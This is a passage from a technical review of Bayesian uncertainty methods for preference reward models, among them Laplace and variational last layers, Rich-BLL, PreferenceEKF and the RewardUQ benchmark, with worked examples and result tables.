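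Two smaller findings matter to anyone who plans to use the variance itself. First, cutting the weight on the head's divergence by a factor of 1,000 left the CIFAR-10 loss unchanged at 0.160. In a regression with fixed features, the same change would multiply the data's contribution to S⁻¹ by 1,000 and shrink standard deviations by a factor of up to 32. Held-out loss is therefore a very weak check on S. Second, two common optimisers both trained well but gave different uncertainty far from the data, where uncertainty matters most for a reward model.

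### The loss for comparisons

Let Δ be the winner's embedding minus the loser's. Since θ is Gaussian under q, the margin m = θᵀΔ is also Gaussian, with mean μᵀΔ and variance ΔᵀSΔ. The expected loss for a comparison is the average of −log σ(m) over this distribution, which is a one-dimensional integral regardless of the number of features. The integral has no closed form, but numerical integration with about 20 points is accurate and takes almost no time compared with running the backbone.

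There is also a simple upper bound. The second derivative of −log σ is the weight w = σ(1 − σ), which never exceeds ¼. The loss therefore lies below the parabola that touches it at the mean margin m̄ and has curvature ¼:

−log σ(m) ≤ −log σ(m̄) − (1 − σ(m̄))(m − m̄) + (m − m̄)²/8.

Averaging over q removes the middle term and turns the squared deviation into the variance, so

E_q[−log σ(m)] ≤ −log σ(μᵀΔ) + ΔᵀSΔ/8.

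The complete loss is then

Σ [−log σ(μᵀΔ) + ΔᵀSΔ/8] + ½(λ‖μ‖² + λ tr S − log det S).

On frozen features, the terms that contain μ are the function J from the Laplace fit, so μ is the MAP estimate. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

S⁻¹ = λI + ¼ Σ ΔΔᵀ.

The earlier shortcut, which replaced every w with its maximum, gave this same matrix, but here it is the exact optimum of a valid bound. In the two-feature example, it again gives the first weight a standard deviation of 0.45.

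Numerical integration gives S⁻¹ = λI + Σ E_q[w] ΔΔᵀ. This has the same form as the Laplace matrix, but each weight is averaged over the plausible margins instead of evaluated at one margin. The table compares the methods on the first weight in the example, with 12 wins in 16 comparisons and with 16 wins in 16.

| Method | Mean, 12 wins | Standard deviation, 12 wins | Mean, 16 wins | Standard deviation, 16 wins |
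|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.84 | 0.48 | 1.97 | 0.61 |
| Variational, bound | 0.84 | 0.45 | 1.97 | 0.45 |
| Variational, numerical integration | 0.87 | 0.49 | 2.05 | 0.61 |
| Exact posterior | 0.87 | 0.49 | 2.05 | 0.62 |

Numerical integration is the most accurate method here. With the bound, S doesn't depend on which response won, so the bound misses the extra uncertainty after 16 straight wins. The error grows when the prior is weak. With 16 wins and λ = 0.01, the bound gives a standard deviation of 0.50, but the exact posterior has one above 5. The bound is adequate when most predictions are fairly close to even odds, but training the backbone on the comparisons tends to increase the margins.

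Copying the classification loss of Harrison and colleagues would be a mistake. Their bound adds half the variance of each class's score before comparing the classes, so a developer who treats the two rewards as class scores would penalise the variance of each reward, including the part that the two responses share. For example, suppose the earlier embeddings (1, 3) and (0, 3), which differ only in directness, are compared and the first response wins. The true expected loss is about 0.38 and the margin bound gives 0.39, but the copied formula gives 4.93. Nearly all of the excess comes from uncertainty about the value of humour, which cancels in the comparison.

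### The effect on the features

The variance penalty depends on Δ, so it changes the backbone as well as the head. For one comparison, the gradient of the bounded loss with respect to Δ is

−(1 − σ(μᵀΔ))μ + SΔ/4.

The first term comes from the ordinary loss, and a descent step on it moves the winner and loser further apart along the fitted head. The second term shrinks Δ, most strongly in directions where uncertainty about the head is greatest.

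Suppose training continues from the 16 comparisons, with S = diag(0.20, 1), and the next winner is one unit more direct and two units funnier than the loser. The gradient is about (−0.20, 0.50), so a gradient descent step increases the difference in directness and, more strongly, reduces the difference in humour.

This is useful regularisation if humour has nothing to do with what labellers like. But the penalty on humour is large because the labellers have provided almost no evidence about it. A backbone that learns to compress differences in humour will compress them for new responses too, so a much funnier response may get a small Δ and a small variance even though nobody knows how much labellers value humour. Training lowers the loss by reducing variance on the training pairs, and the loss has no term that keeps variance high on unfamiliar ones.

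How much joint training changes the features depends on the size of the dataset. At the optimal S, the variance penalties sum to ½(r − λ tr S) over the whole dataset, which is always less than half the number of features. For 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, that is at most 0.02 per comparison, while a prediction of even odds has a loss of 0.69. With 5,000 comparisons, the average penalty could reach 0.41. Joint training should therefore produce nearly the same features as ordinary training on a large dataset, and noticeably different ones on a small dataset.

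### The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, train a language-model backbone and a random final layer together, in a design that differs from a variational last layer in several ways. The backbone's embedding sets the parameters of a distribution over 1,024 non-negative factors for each response. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors, and the weights are also random and non-negative. Priors on both favour values near zero, so only a few factors should matter for any one response. The random factors are meant to represent noise in the labels, and the random weights to represent epistemic uncertainty.

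Each weight has its own independent distribution, which can make the variance of a margin badly wrong, as with the diagonal Laplace approximation.

The experiments used LoRA to train two Gemma models, each with about two billion weights, on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. The baselines included an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, an ensemble of three, GRM (which also trains the reward model to generate text) and InfoRM (which passes the embedding through a noisy bottleneck). The table gives the accuracy of the older Gemma model after training on 40,000 comparisons. The last three columns show accuracy on test sets from outside the training data.

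| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

Gains over the Bradley-Terry model were smaller with the newer Gemma model, between 2.7 and 4.0 points. Gains were largest when data were scarce or noisy. On RewardBench, 1,000 training comparisons were enough to match the accuracy that the Bradley-Terry model reached with 20,000.

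The new model's scores also depended less on length. On RM-Bench's hard subset, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But accuracy on that subset rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

None of these gains can be credited to the random final weights, because the model also differs from the Bradley-Terry baseline in having an extra layer, non-negative factors, sparse priors and random factors. Duan and colleagues also list a learning rate five times as high as the baseline's. An informative control would keep the non-negative layer and the learning rate but fix the weights, and the main comparisons don't include one.

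There are also signs that the Bayesian part contributes little to the gain. In a true variational bound, the divergence of each response's factors from their prior has a weight of 1. Here the weight is 0.00001, so training can narrow those distributions almost freely, and their spread isn't a reliable measure of posterior uncertainty. Reducing the weight by another factor of ten left RewardBench accuracy at 72.7%, about the same as the reported 72.5%. InfoRM, whose randomness is in the representation, also achieves most of the RewardBench gain.

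Duan and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on sparsity. In about a quarter of the test cases they analysed, some factors favoured the wrong response and near-zero weights suppressed them. This plausibly explains the improvement, but fixed weights could also suppress those factors.

The other experiments don't isolate the head either. The researchers updated only the head of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model, and raised its RewardBench average from 93.1 to 93.6. They then used the updated model to train two language models by reinforcement learning, and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models on eight benchmarks. But the printed averages for the starting models don't match the individual scores. Averaging those scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points, and nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from TriviaQA and the reading test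 RACE.

In a best-of-n test with up to 405 responses, a separate reward model rated the new model's picks above the Bradley-Terry model's. That separate model was trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may reflect some of the biases in that data.

### Uncertainty that is linear in the features

Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, criticise variational last layers for allowing uncertainty only in the final linear step. Such a classifier can represent uncertainty about where a boundary lies, but it considers only boundaries that are linear in the learned features. They also object that the output distribution before the likelihood is always Gaussian, so it cannot be skewed or heavy-tailed.

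The first objection applies to reward models. Suppose the responses in the example's 16 comparisons all had directness scores between 0 and 1, and a new pair has scores of 5 and 6. Its Δ is still (1, 0), so the margin has the same standard deviation as before, even though no labeller has seen responses this blunt. Perhaps people like directness up to a point and then find it rude. Unless the backbone already has a feature whose slope changes near that point, no head weights can represent this preference, and the posterior gives it no probability.

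CF-VI makes the weights of a nonlinear layer random and computes the distribution of the layer's output without sampling. In the paper that introduced it, CF-VI had the lowest calibration error of any method tested on CIFAR-100, about 35% below the next best. CF-VI is less expressive, however, because its random weights must be independent of one another, whereas S can represent correlations between all the weights in the head.

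The objection to the Gaussian assumption seems less serious for comparisons. The main example given for it is predicting the size of insurance claims, where rare, enormous values matter, but a win-or-loss label has no such tail. Even if the exact posterior is somewhat skewed, a margin that sums contributions from thousands of features will often be close to Gaussian.

A broader benchmark suggests that a more expressive method might help on unfamiliar inputs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared uncertainty methods on a standard image classifier. An ordinary single network was hard to beat at abstaining on images the classifier would probably get wrong, but ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at recognising images unlike the training data. For a reward model, good results on familiar comparisons would likewise be weak evidence that its uncertainty is useful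 on unfamiliar responses.

### When to prefer joint training

With a frozen backbone, there is little reason to learn S by gradient descent. The Laplace fit takes seconds, and the variance bound has a closed form but is usually less accurate. If many margins are large, a variational fit with numerical integration is worth the extra programming.

For a backbone that trains once on a large, fixed dataset, ordinary training followed by a Laplace fit is the simpler choice, since the variance penalty would barely change the features. Joint training still uses the same labels for both the backbone and the head.

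Joint training is more attractive when new comparisons keep arriving and the backbone keeps changing. A Laplace fit then requires embedding all the old responses again after each update, which took a little over two hours in the example with 100,000 comparisons. A variational head has a current S at every step, and Harrison and colleagues suggest using it for active learning. Joint training is also more attractive for small datasets, where the penalty is large enough to regularise the features, though it may also compress differences that will matter later.

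Reward models usually train for a single pass over the data, while the CIFAR experiments used 300, so the covariance S may not have time to converge. S should start at the prior covariance, which is already correct in directions the comparisons don't cover. After training with the bound, a developer can compute λI + ¼ Σ ΔΔᵀ on the final features and compare its inverse with the learned S. If the two differ a lot, it's better to discard the learned S and do a Laplace fit on those features.

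## What the head's posterior leaves out

The head's posterior is conditional on the embeddings, whether it comes from a Laplace fit or a variational last layer. It therefore omits uncertainty about the backbone, even though another backbone might have fitted the same comparisons equally well.

### Two parts of the variance

Write φ for a setting of the backbone, and imagine a posterior over backbones as well as heads. The law of total variance splits the variance of a margin m into two parts:

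Var(m) = E_φ[Var(m | φ)] + Var_φ(E[m | φ]).

The first part of the margin's variance is the head's variance, averaged over the backbones that are plausible given the data. The second is the variance of the mean margin across those backbones. A Bayesian last layer computes Var(m | φ) only for the backbone that training produced, so it omits the second part and replaces the average in the first with a single value, which could be above or below that average.

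In the earlier example of the very blunt responses, every response in the 16 original comparisons had a directness score between 0 and 1. A new pair has scores of 6 and 5. Three backbones might compute the same feature for scores up to 3 and differ only above that, so all three would fit the 16 comparisons equally well.

| The feature above a score of 3 | Δ for the new pair | Mean margin | Standard deviation |
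|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 1 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Stays flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls at the same rate | −1 | −0.84 | 0.48 |

If the three backbones are equally plausible, the head's average variance is 0.15 and the variance of the mean margins is 0.47. The total variance is 0.62 (a standard deviation of 0.79), and three quarters of it comes from uncertainty about the feature. A Bayesian last layer would give a standard deviation of 0.48 or 0, depending on its backbone.

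Differences between backbones add to the second part only if they change the predicted margins. Reordering a backbone's features, for example, changes the head but not the predictions, so it adds nothing.

### Responses with the same embedding

The flat feature in the table is a mild case of feature collapse, in which a backbone maps responses that differ in an important way to the same or nearly the same embedding. If two embeddings are identical, Δ = 0, so the mean margin θᵀΔ is 0 for every head and the variance ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ is 0 for every H. The model then predicts 50%, and its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero.

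Labels can't correct this, because a comparison with Δ = 0 adds nothing to H and has no effect on θ. The prediction stays at 50% even if the same response wins a thousand times in a row. The model treats the 50% preference as certain, although it can't represent the difference between the two responses. A developer who picks comparisons by their posterior variance would therefore never pick this one.

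Embeddings that are close together cause almost the same problem. Suppose two long answers differ only in one wrong digit, and their embeddings differ by Δ = (0.01, 0). With λ = 1, after 1,000 comparisons that all favour the correct answer, its predicted chance of winning the next one is 51.2%, with a 95% range of 50.7% to 51.7%. It would take 40,000 evenly split comparisons for the data to carry as much weight as the prior in this direction. A weaker prior would help, but λ applies to every feature, so it would also make the model very uncertain about features on a normal scale.

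### A preference that no head can express

Sometimes the embedding keeps the distinction, but the reward isn't a linear function of the embedding. Suppose people like moderately direct answers best, and the backbone has a feature for directness but none for its square. Labellers compare 500 pairs of answers with directness scores of 1 and 0, and the more direct answer wins 75% of the time. In another 500 pairs, with scores of 2 and 1, it wins 25% of the time. Every comparison has Δ = 1, and the more direct answer wins half of them overall.

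The head's estimate is therefore 0, with a standard deviation of 0.063 at λ = 1. The model predicts 50% for both kinds of pair, with a 95% range of 47% to 53%, while the true figures are 75% and 25%. More comparisons would only narrow the range around 50%. The posterior is converging on the best linear head, and its variance measures uncertainty about which head that is, without accounting for the possibility that no linear head is good.

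Adding the squared score as a second feature would fix this fault, but not collapse. A head with weights of about 2.2 and −1.1 then reproduces both win rates. The random nonlinear layer of Thompson and colleagues, described in the previous section, should also help, because it can compute nonlinear functions of its inputs. In their design, though, that layer can sit on an ordinary deterministic network, and if that network gives two responses the same vector, every draw of the later weights gives them the same score.

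### Using the comparisons twice

Using the same comparisons to train the backbone and then determine the head's posterior can go badly wrong. In an extreme case, coin tosses decide the labels of 100 comparisons, and the backbone is flexible enough to memorise them. Training moves each winner one unit above the loser along a single feature.

The Bayesian head is now fitted to 100 wins out of 100, all with Δ = 1. With λ = 1, its estimate is 3.36 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so the correct value of 0 is almost seven standard deviations away. If the backbone also separates new pairs by one unit, the win probability averaged over the posterior is 96%, when the true probability is 50%. With a feature fixed before seeing the labels, the estimate would be close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

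Training usually makes only one pass through the data, so memorisation is much weaker than this, but the error has the same direction and its size cannot be determined from the posterior.

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the backbone on most of the comparisons and fit the head on the rest, splitting the data by prompt. Setting aside 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons would leave the head with more than twice as many labels as it has features. Its posterior would then be valid given those features, but it would still omit uncertainty about the features themselves, and the developer would lose a tenth of the data for training them.

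### Training features on the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, penalises overly flexible heads but doesn't prevent this overfitting, because it averages over the head's weights while training only maximises it over the backbone's. In the coin-toss example, the log evidence is −69.3 for a backbone that treats every pair as a toss-up and −9.8 for the backbone that memorised the labels, so the evidence favours the memorising backbone by a factor of nearly 10²⁶. The penalty applies only to the one head weight that this backbone needs, not to the backbone weights used to memorise the labels.

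Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, describe the same problem for numerical outputs. When they trained features on the marginal likelihood, the many free parameters caused overfitting and tended to push the estimated noise variance towards zero. They added a penalty on the network's weights to limit this. The variational loss in the previous section is a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, so it also doesn't prevent the backbone from memorising the training data.

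| Fault | Frozen general-purpose model | Frozen existing reward model | Backbone fine-tuned on the same comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost distinctions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward not linear in the features | Yes | Yes, though probably less | Less on pairs like the training data |
| Comparisons used twice | No | Only if its earlier training included them | Yes |
| Features overfitted by marginal likelihood | No | No | Only if the evidence or a bound on it trained them |

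Freezing the backbone therefore removes the two faults that come from reusing labels and leaves the two that come from the representation.

### Tests with a gap in the training data

Ober and Rasmussen tested how these faults affect uncertainty in small regression problems. They used networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units and compared several ways of training the features. The simplest was the 2015 method of Snoek and colleagues, which trains the network in the ordinary way and then fits a Bayesian regression on its features. Ober and Rasmussen point out that nothing in ordinary training favors features that would make the uncertainty sensible away from the data.

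The neural-linear models generally did well on standard datasets with randomly chosen test points. The results were very different when the same datasets were split to leave a gap in the training data, with the test points inside it. There the simple recipe failed catastrophically on some datasets, particularly energy and naval, because it made confident predictions where it had no data. The features trained on the marginal likelihood with a weight penalty did worst of all. A variant that also trained its features on the marginal likelihood, but integrated out the noise variance, did by far the best when carefully tuned.

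So training on the evidence doesn't always fail. But the remedy that worked has no direct counterpart in a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry likelihood has no separate noise variance to integrate out. A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data would have shown almost none of this, and that lesson carries over more easily to reward models.

Gaps in the training data are hard for a last layer because its standard deviation, √(zᵀSz), is a norm of the feature vector z. A norm at a point on the straight line between two others can't exceed the larger of its values at those two. If the backbone places an unfamiliar input between two familiar ones in this way, the unfamiliar input's error bar can't exceed the larger of theirs, however far apart they are. This can easily happen in ReLU networks because they compute piecewise linear functions.

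One response is to train the features with the later uncertainty estimate in mind. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) does this with a method called LUNA, which attaches several temporary linear heads to one network. The training objective favors heads that fit the data and differ from one another as functions. LUNA then discards these heads and fits an ordinary Bayesian regression to the features. Because the features had to support several different functions that all fit the data, the posterior over the new head can spread across such functions.

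*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) tested LUNA on six datasets with gaps. On five, LUNA's epistemic uncertainty was at least one standard deviation higher inside the gap than outside. Only an ensemble of networks was as consistent, and every method did poorly on the sixth dataset. These are again small regression problems. The same objective could train a reward model with several heads, but this would require deciding how much agreement between heads to give up and on which responses they should differ.

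### Ensembles that share a backbone

The most direct way to estimate the missing part of the variance is to train several reward models and measure how much their margins vary. Suppose three models with separately fine-tuned backbones give margins of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1 for the same pair, and each head's posterior has a variance of 0.10. The variance of the three margins is 0.43, and adding the 0.10 gives an estimated total of 0.53. The standard deviation is then 0.73, compared with 0.32 from a single head.

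This requires three training runs. Training several heads on one shared, frozen backbone would take less computation, but the head's loss J has a single minimum, so heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons will all reach the same weights, regardless of their starting weights or the order of the comparisons. Any disagreement between them comes from stopping early. Training each head on a different random sample of the comparisons produces a real spread, but this approximates the same head variance that the Laplace formula gives with almost no extra computation.

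The sparse evidence on language models points the same way. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* summarises a 2024 comparison by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which ensembles of LoRA adapters helped best-of-n sampling about as much as ensembles of whole models, while ensembles of last layers brought only limited improvement. It cites a 2022 paper by Gleave and Irving for the last-layer result. Unlike heads on a shared backbone, adapters can capture some of the second part of the variance because they change the features.

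### Rich-BLL: adding the backbone's gradients

A single trained network already contains some information about how its features might have been different, so training extra models isn't the only option. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use this information in a method they call Rich-BLL (richer Bayesian last layer).

If every weight in the network moves slightly from its trained value, the reward changes by approximately the sum of each weight's movement times the derivative of the reward with respect to that weight. This is a linear model with the derivatives as its features. Since r = θᵀz, the derivatives with respect to the head's weights are the embedding z. Let g be the vector of derivatives with respect to the backbone's weights. A Gaussian posterior over all the weights then uses the vector (g, z) wherever a Bayesian last layer uses z. This is the linearised Laplace approximation, and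 the inner products of these vectors form the empirical neural tangent kernel.

With N training points and p weights, the calculation takes time proportional to N³ + N²p. For 100,000 comparisons and eight billion weights, the second term alone is 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, 50 times what it took to embed all the responses. Rich-BLL avoids this by approximating g with a linear function of z:

1. Compute z and g for the training inputs.
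2. Find the matrix A that minimises Σ‖g − Az‖².
3. Replace (g, z) with (Az, z).
4. Carry out the usual Bayesian regression.

The projection makes the method cheap because everything now depends on z. If all the weights have independent priors with variance 1, the prior variance of a reward is ‖Az‖² + ‖z‖², which equals zᵀ(I + AᵀA)z. An ordinary last layer whose head has prior covariance I + AᵀA, instead of I, would give exactly the same number. The posterior covariance of the head is

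S = (Σ zzᵀ/s² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹,

and the mean prediction stays the one that the trained network gives.

This form also makes it easy to prove that the variance is never lower than the plain last layer's. AᵀA has no negative eigenvalues, so the inverse of I + AᵀA is at most I in every direction. The prior therefore contributes no more precision than it does in the plain last layer, while the data contribute the same amount. Inverting the sum gives a covariance at least as large. The proof assumes that both methods use the same noise variance and prior scale. If a developer tunes these separately for each method, the ordering may not hold.

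In the two-feature example, suppose AᵀA is 3 times the identity, which raises the prior standard deviation of each weight from 1 to 2. With the weights w held fixed, the standard deviation rises from 0.48 to 0.53 for directness and from 1 to 2 for humour. The correction matters most where labellers have provided the least evidence. A real AᵀA would widen the prior unevenly, and most in directions where the backbone's weights strongly influence the reward.

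For comparisons, the corresponding matrix is H = Σ w ΔΔᵀ + λ(I + AᵀA)⁻¹. It would make sense to fit A by predicting the difference in g between the two responses from Δ, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues didn't test this case.

### Why the projection can't restore a distinction

Two responses with the same embedding can still have different gradients g, since a small change to the backbone's weights might separate them. The full calculation with (g, z) would then give their margin a positive variance. Rich-BLL replaces both gradients with Az, which is the same vector for both responses, so Δ in the last formula is 0. A wider prior changes S, but ΔᵀSΔ remains 0.

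Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues analyse the error from the projection. They define a residual, the part of the gradients that no linear function of z can reproduce, and prove that the variance is close to the full calculation's if the residual is small on both the training and test inputs. For a collapsed pair, the test residual is large. They show that a few directions account for most of the variation in their own networks' gradients and argue that the residual should therefore be small, but they acknowledge that this alone doesn't show that the embedding captures those directions.

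The method can also use a random subset of the training data, with an error bound that doesn't grow with the size of the full dataset. But the bound applies only when the subset is large enough, which implies a minimum size that grows with the square of the number of features. For 95% confidence, the minimum is about 3.5 million examples with 50 features, far more than the regression datasets in the experiments contain, and about 36 billion with 4,096 features. Subsampling made little difference in most of the experiments, but the bound doesn't explain that result.

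In the published comparison, Rich-BLL's running time is of the same order as a plain last layer's, but the comparison covers only the linear algebra, not the backward passes that compute the gradients. For an eight-billion-weight model, each gradient has eight billion entries, so the method compresses it with a random projection as soon as it is computed. Forward and backward passes for 20,000 responses would take about 40 minutes on the hardware assumed earlier, plus the time for the projection. That is practical to do once, but less so after every update to the backbone.

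### The wheel bandit

The clearest test of Rich-BLL is the wheel bandit, a simulated problem that Riquelme and colleagues designed in 2018 to penalize learners that stop exploring too early. At each step, the learner sees a random point in a disc of radius 1 and chooses one of five actions. Inside a circle of radius δ, one safe action is slightly better than the others. In the ring outside it, one of the other four actions gives a far higher reward, and which one depends on the quarter of the disc the point is in. When δ = 0.99, the ring covers only 2% of the disc, so a learner that settles on the safe action is right almost all the time.

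All the learners used Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the posterior and takes the best action under that draw. A learner whose posterior is too narrow keeps drawing nearly the same model and never finds the large rewards. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, and the table gives it as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
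|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian last layer | 1.20 | 5.30 | 55.8 |
| Rich-BLL | 0.48 | 2.60 | 21.8 |
| Rich-BLL with subsampling | 0.50 | 2.63 | 22.3 |
| Variational last layer | 0.46 | 2.54 | 24.4 |

Rich-BLL cuts the plain last layer's regret by more than half at every level of difficulty. This is good evidence that the plain version's variance was too small for this task. It is weaker evidence that the correction has to come from the backbone, because the variational last layer did about as well with a distribution on the head alone. At δ = 0.99, the variational layer's regret is about one and a half standard errors higher than Rich-BLL's. Small differences mean little here, because the variational figures come from the 2024 paper by Harrison and colleagues, not from a new run under the same conditions.

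The published tables don't include a plain last layer with a wider prior as a control. Since Rich-BLL is mathematically a change of prior, this control would show whether the particular shape of AᵀA matters or whether any increase in variance would have kept the learner exploring.

### Regression and unfamiliar inputs

On five regression datasets, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues measured the average negative log-likelihood of the test data, for which lower is better.

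| Method | Boston | Concrete | Energy | Power | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian last layer | 2.78 | 3.39 | 0.92 | 2.82 | 1.03 |
| Rich-BLL | 2.61 | 3.10 | 0.75 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| Variational last layer | 2.75 | 3.19 | 0.74 | 2.78 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of networks | 2.48 | 3.15 | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.98 |

Rich-BLL beats the plain last layer on all five datasets, most clearly on Concrete and Energy. The Boston result is doubtful. The main results give 2.62 for the version that uses 40% of the data, but a separate experiment that varied the percentage gives between 2.79 and 2.83 for every setting from 30% to 90%, which would mean no improvement over the plain last layer.

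They also checked whether the variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher variance than a random familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With red wines as the familiar data and white wines as the unfamiliar, the AUROC rose from 0.88 for the plain last layer to 0.96, compared with 0.95 for the variational one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.88 to 0.91 on photographs of house numbers, and from 0.62 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR-100 comparison is the hardest because those images look much like the familiar ones, and even the improved score is not far above guessing. Telling a subtly bad response from a good one is probably more like telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images than like spotting house numbers.

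None of these experiments used a language model or pairwise comparisons, and the largest network had about five million weights.

### PreferenceEKF: a posterior across all the layers

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, learn a reward model from comparisons. Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets every layer of the model vary, but only along 200 directions. The full set of weights is w₀ + Pu, where w₀ is a starting point, P is a fixed matrix with 200 columns, and u is a vector of 200 unknown numbers with a Gaussian posterior.

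The directions come from training the network for 420 steps on eight comparisons. The weights from every second step after the first 20 are kept, and a singular value decomposition extracts the main directions in which they moved. Random directions also work, and do as well or better when there are enough of them.

An extended Kalman filter then updates the posterior after each new comparison. It linearizes the win probability around the current mean of u and updates the mean and covariance in closed form. The filter is fast because it doesn't revisit old comparisons.

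Because u affects every layer, different draws from the posterior give different embeddings. Two responses with the same embedding at w₀ may have different embeddings in other draws, which gives their margin a positive variance. A Bayesian last layer and Rich-BLL can't give such a pair a positive variance. But this method does so only if at least one of the 200 directions separates the two responses, and it assigns zero variance to every other direction in weight space.

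The filter also replaces the label variance w, which is 0.25 at even odds, with a constant 0.07. An evenly matched comparison therefore counts for at least 3.6 times as much as it should. One the model predicts with 99% confidence counts for less than a third as much as it should. Zhou and Biyik tuned this constant along with the other noise settings, and report that performance is sensitive to all of them.

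They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking robots and mazes. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 60 comparisons after the initial eight. The labels came from the task's true reward, with some errors added. The most useful baseline here used Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of the last layer alone. They scored each method by how quickly the likelihood of held-out labels improved as comparisons arrived.

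PreferenceEKF clearly beat an ensemble of five networks, dropout, and a Laplace approximation over the whole network. Its advantage over the last-layer posterior was 0.01 (p = 0.064), and Zhou and Biyik describe the two as on par. Covering more of the network therefore didn't guarantee better results. The whole-network Laplace approximation did much worse than the last-layer sampler, although its single prior precision of 1,000 may partly explain the gap.

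Zhou and Biyik also compared choosing the most informative comparison with choosing at random. The gain was 0.01 for PreferenceEKF, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077), and 0.03 for the last-layer posterior (p < 0.001). So on these tasks, the last layer's uncertainty was good enough to improve the choice of comparisons, even with its features fixed between updates. When they replaced the simulated labels with labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the new labels well. They attributed this to differences between the workers, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent.

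The largest difference was in running time. PreferenceEKF took about 12 minutes and the last-layer sampler 13 hours. The sampler spent most of that time drawing more than 500 samples after every label, which a Laplace fit to the head would have avoided.

Zhou and Biyik say it's unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of language models. For eight billion weights, P would have 1.6 trillion entries and take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Restricting the directions to LoRA adapters would make P manageable. The harder problem is that each draw of u changes the embeddings and therefore needs its own pass through the backbone. A Bayesian last layer computes the embeddings once, which takes a little over two hours for the 200,000 responses from the earlier example. Scoring those responses under 100 draws of u would take about nine days.

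## Choosing the embedding model and testing the uncertainty

The head's posterior is computed from fixed embeddings, so the backbone that produces them is the most important choice in building a Bayesian last layer. *RewardUQ*, a study from ETH Zurich, provides the most direct evidence on this choice. It fitted a Bayesian head to ten backbones and compared it with three other ways of estimating uncertainty.

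### Ten backbones and four methods

Six of the backbones were general-purpose Qwen3 language models with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights. The other four were the reward-tuned Skywork-Reward-V2 versions of Qwen3, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. The four methods were:

- **Bayesian linear head:** a Laplace approximation on frozen embeddings.
- **Small-network ensemble:** 20 networks, each with two layers of 128 units, trained on the same frozen embeddings. The standard deviation of their scores is the uncertainty.
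- **LoRA ensemble:** eight sets of adapters, each with its own linear head, so the features differ between members.
- **Dropout:** a language model fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's reward depends on how far training has raised its log-probability. Switching off random parts of the embedding 20 times gives 20 versions of that reward.

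The LoRA ensemble and dropout need more computation, so the researchers ran them only on backbones of up to 4 billion weights.

The researchers trained each method on three datasets in turn: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons, labelled by a language model), a Skywork preference set (77,000) and the preference data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They tuned each method's settings on UltraFeedback alone. They tested the methods on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs in which the better response is known, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

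### Counting confident mistakes

Every method gives each response a reward and an interval around it. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction correct if the preferred response has the higher reward, and confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. A good model is confident when it is correct and unsure when it is wrong. The ranking score combines the counts:

score = CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT).

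T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. With α = 0, the score depends only on whether confidence is more common among correct predictions than among wrong ones. With α = 1, a model with no intervals can score well just by being accurate. The study uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 pairs.

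| Model | Confident, correct | Unsure, correct | Confident, wrong | Unsure, wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide intervals | 400 | 300 | 60 | 240 | 0.39 |
| A, narrower intervals | 600 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 0.45 |
| A, no intervals | 700 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B, no intervals | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.62 |

Narrowing model A's intervals raises its score, but it also raises the error rate among its confident predictions from 13% to 20%. That is probably worse for a developer about to optimise a policy against these rewards. Model B has no uncertainty estimate, yet it scores higher than every version of A because it gets 90% of pairs right, compared with 70% for A.

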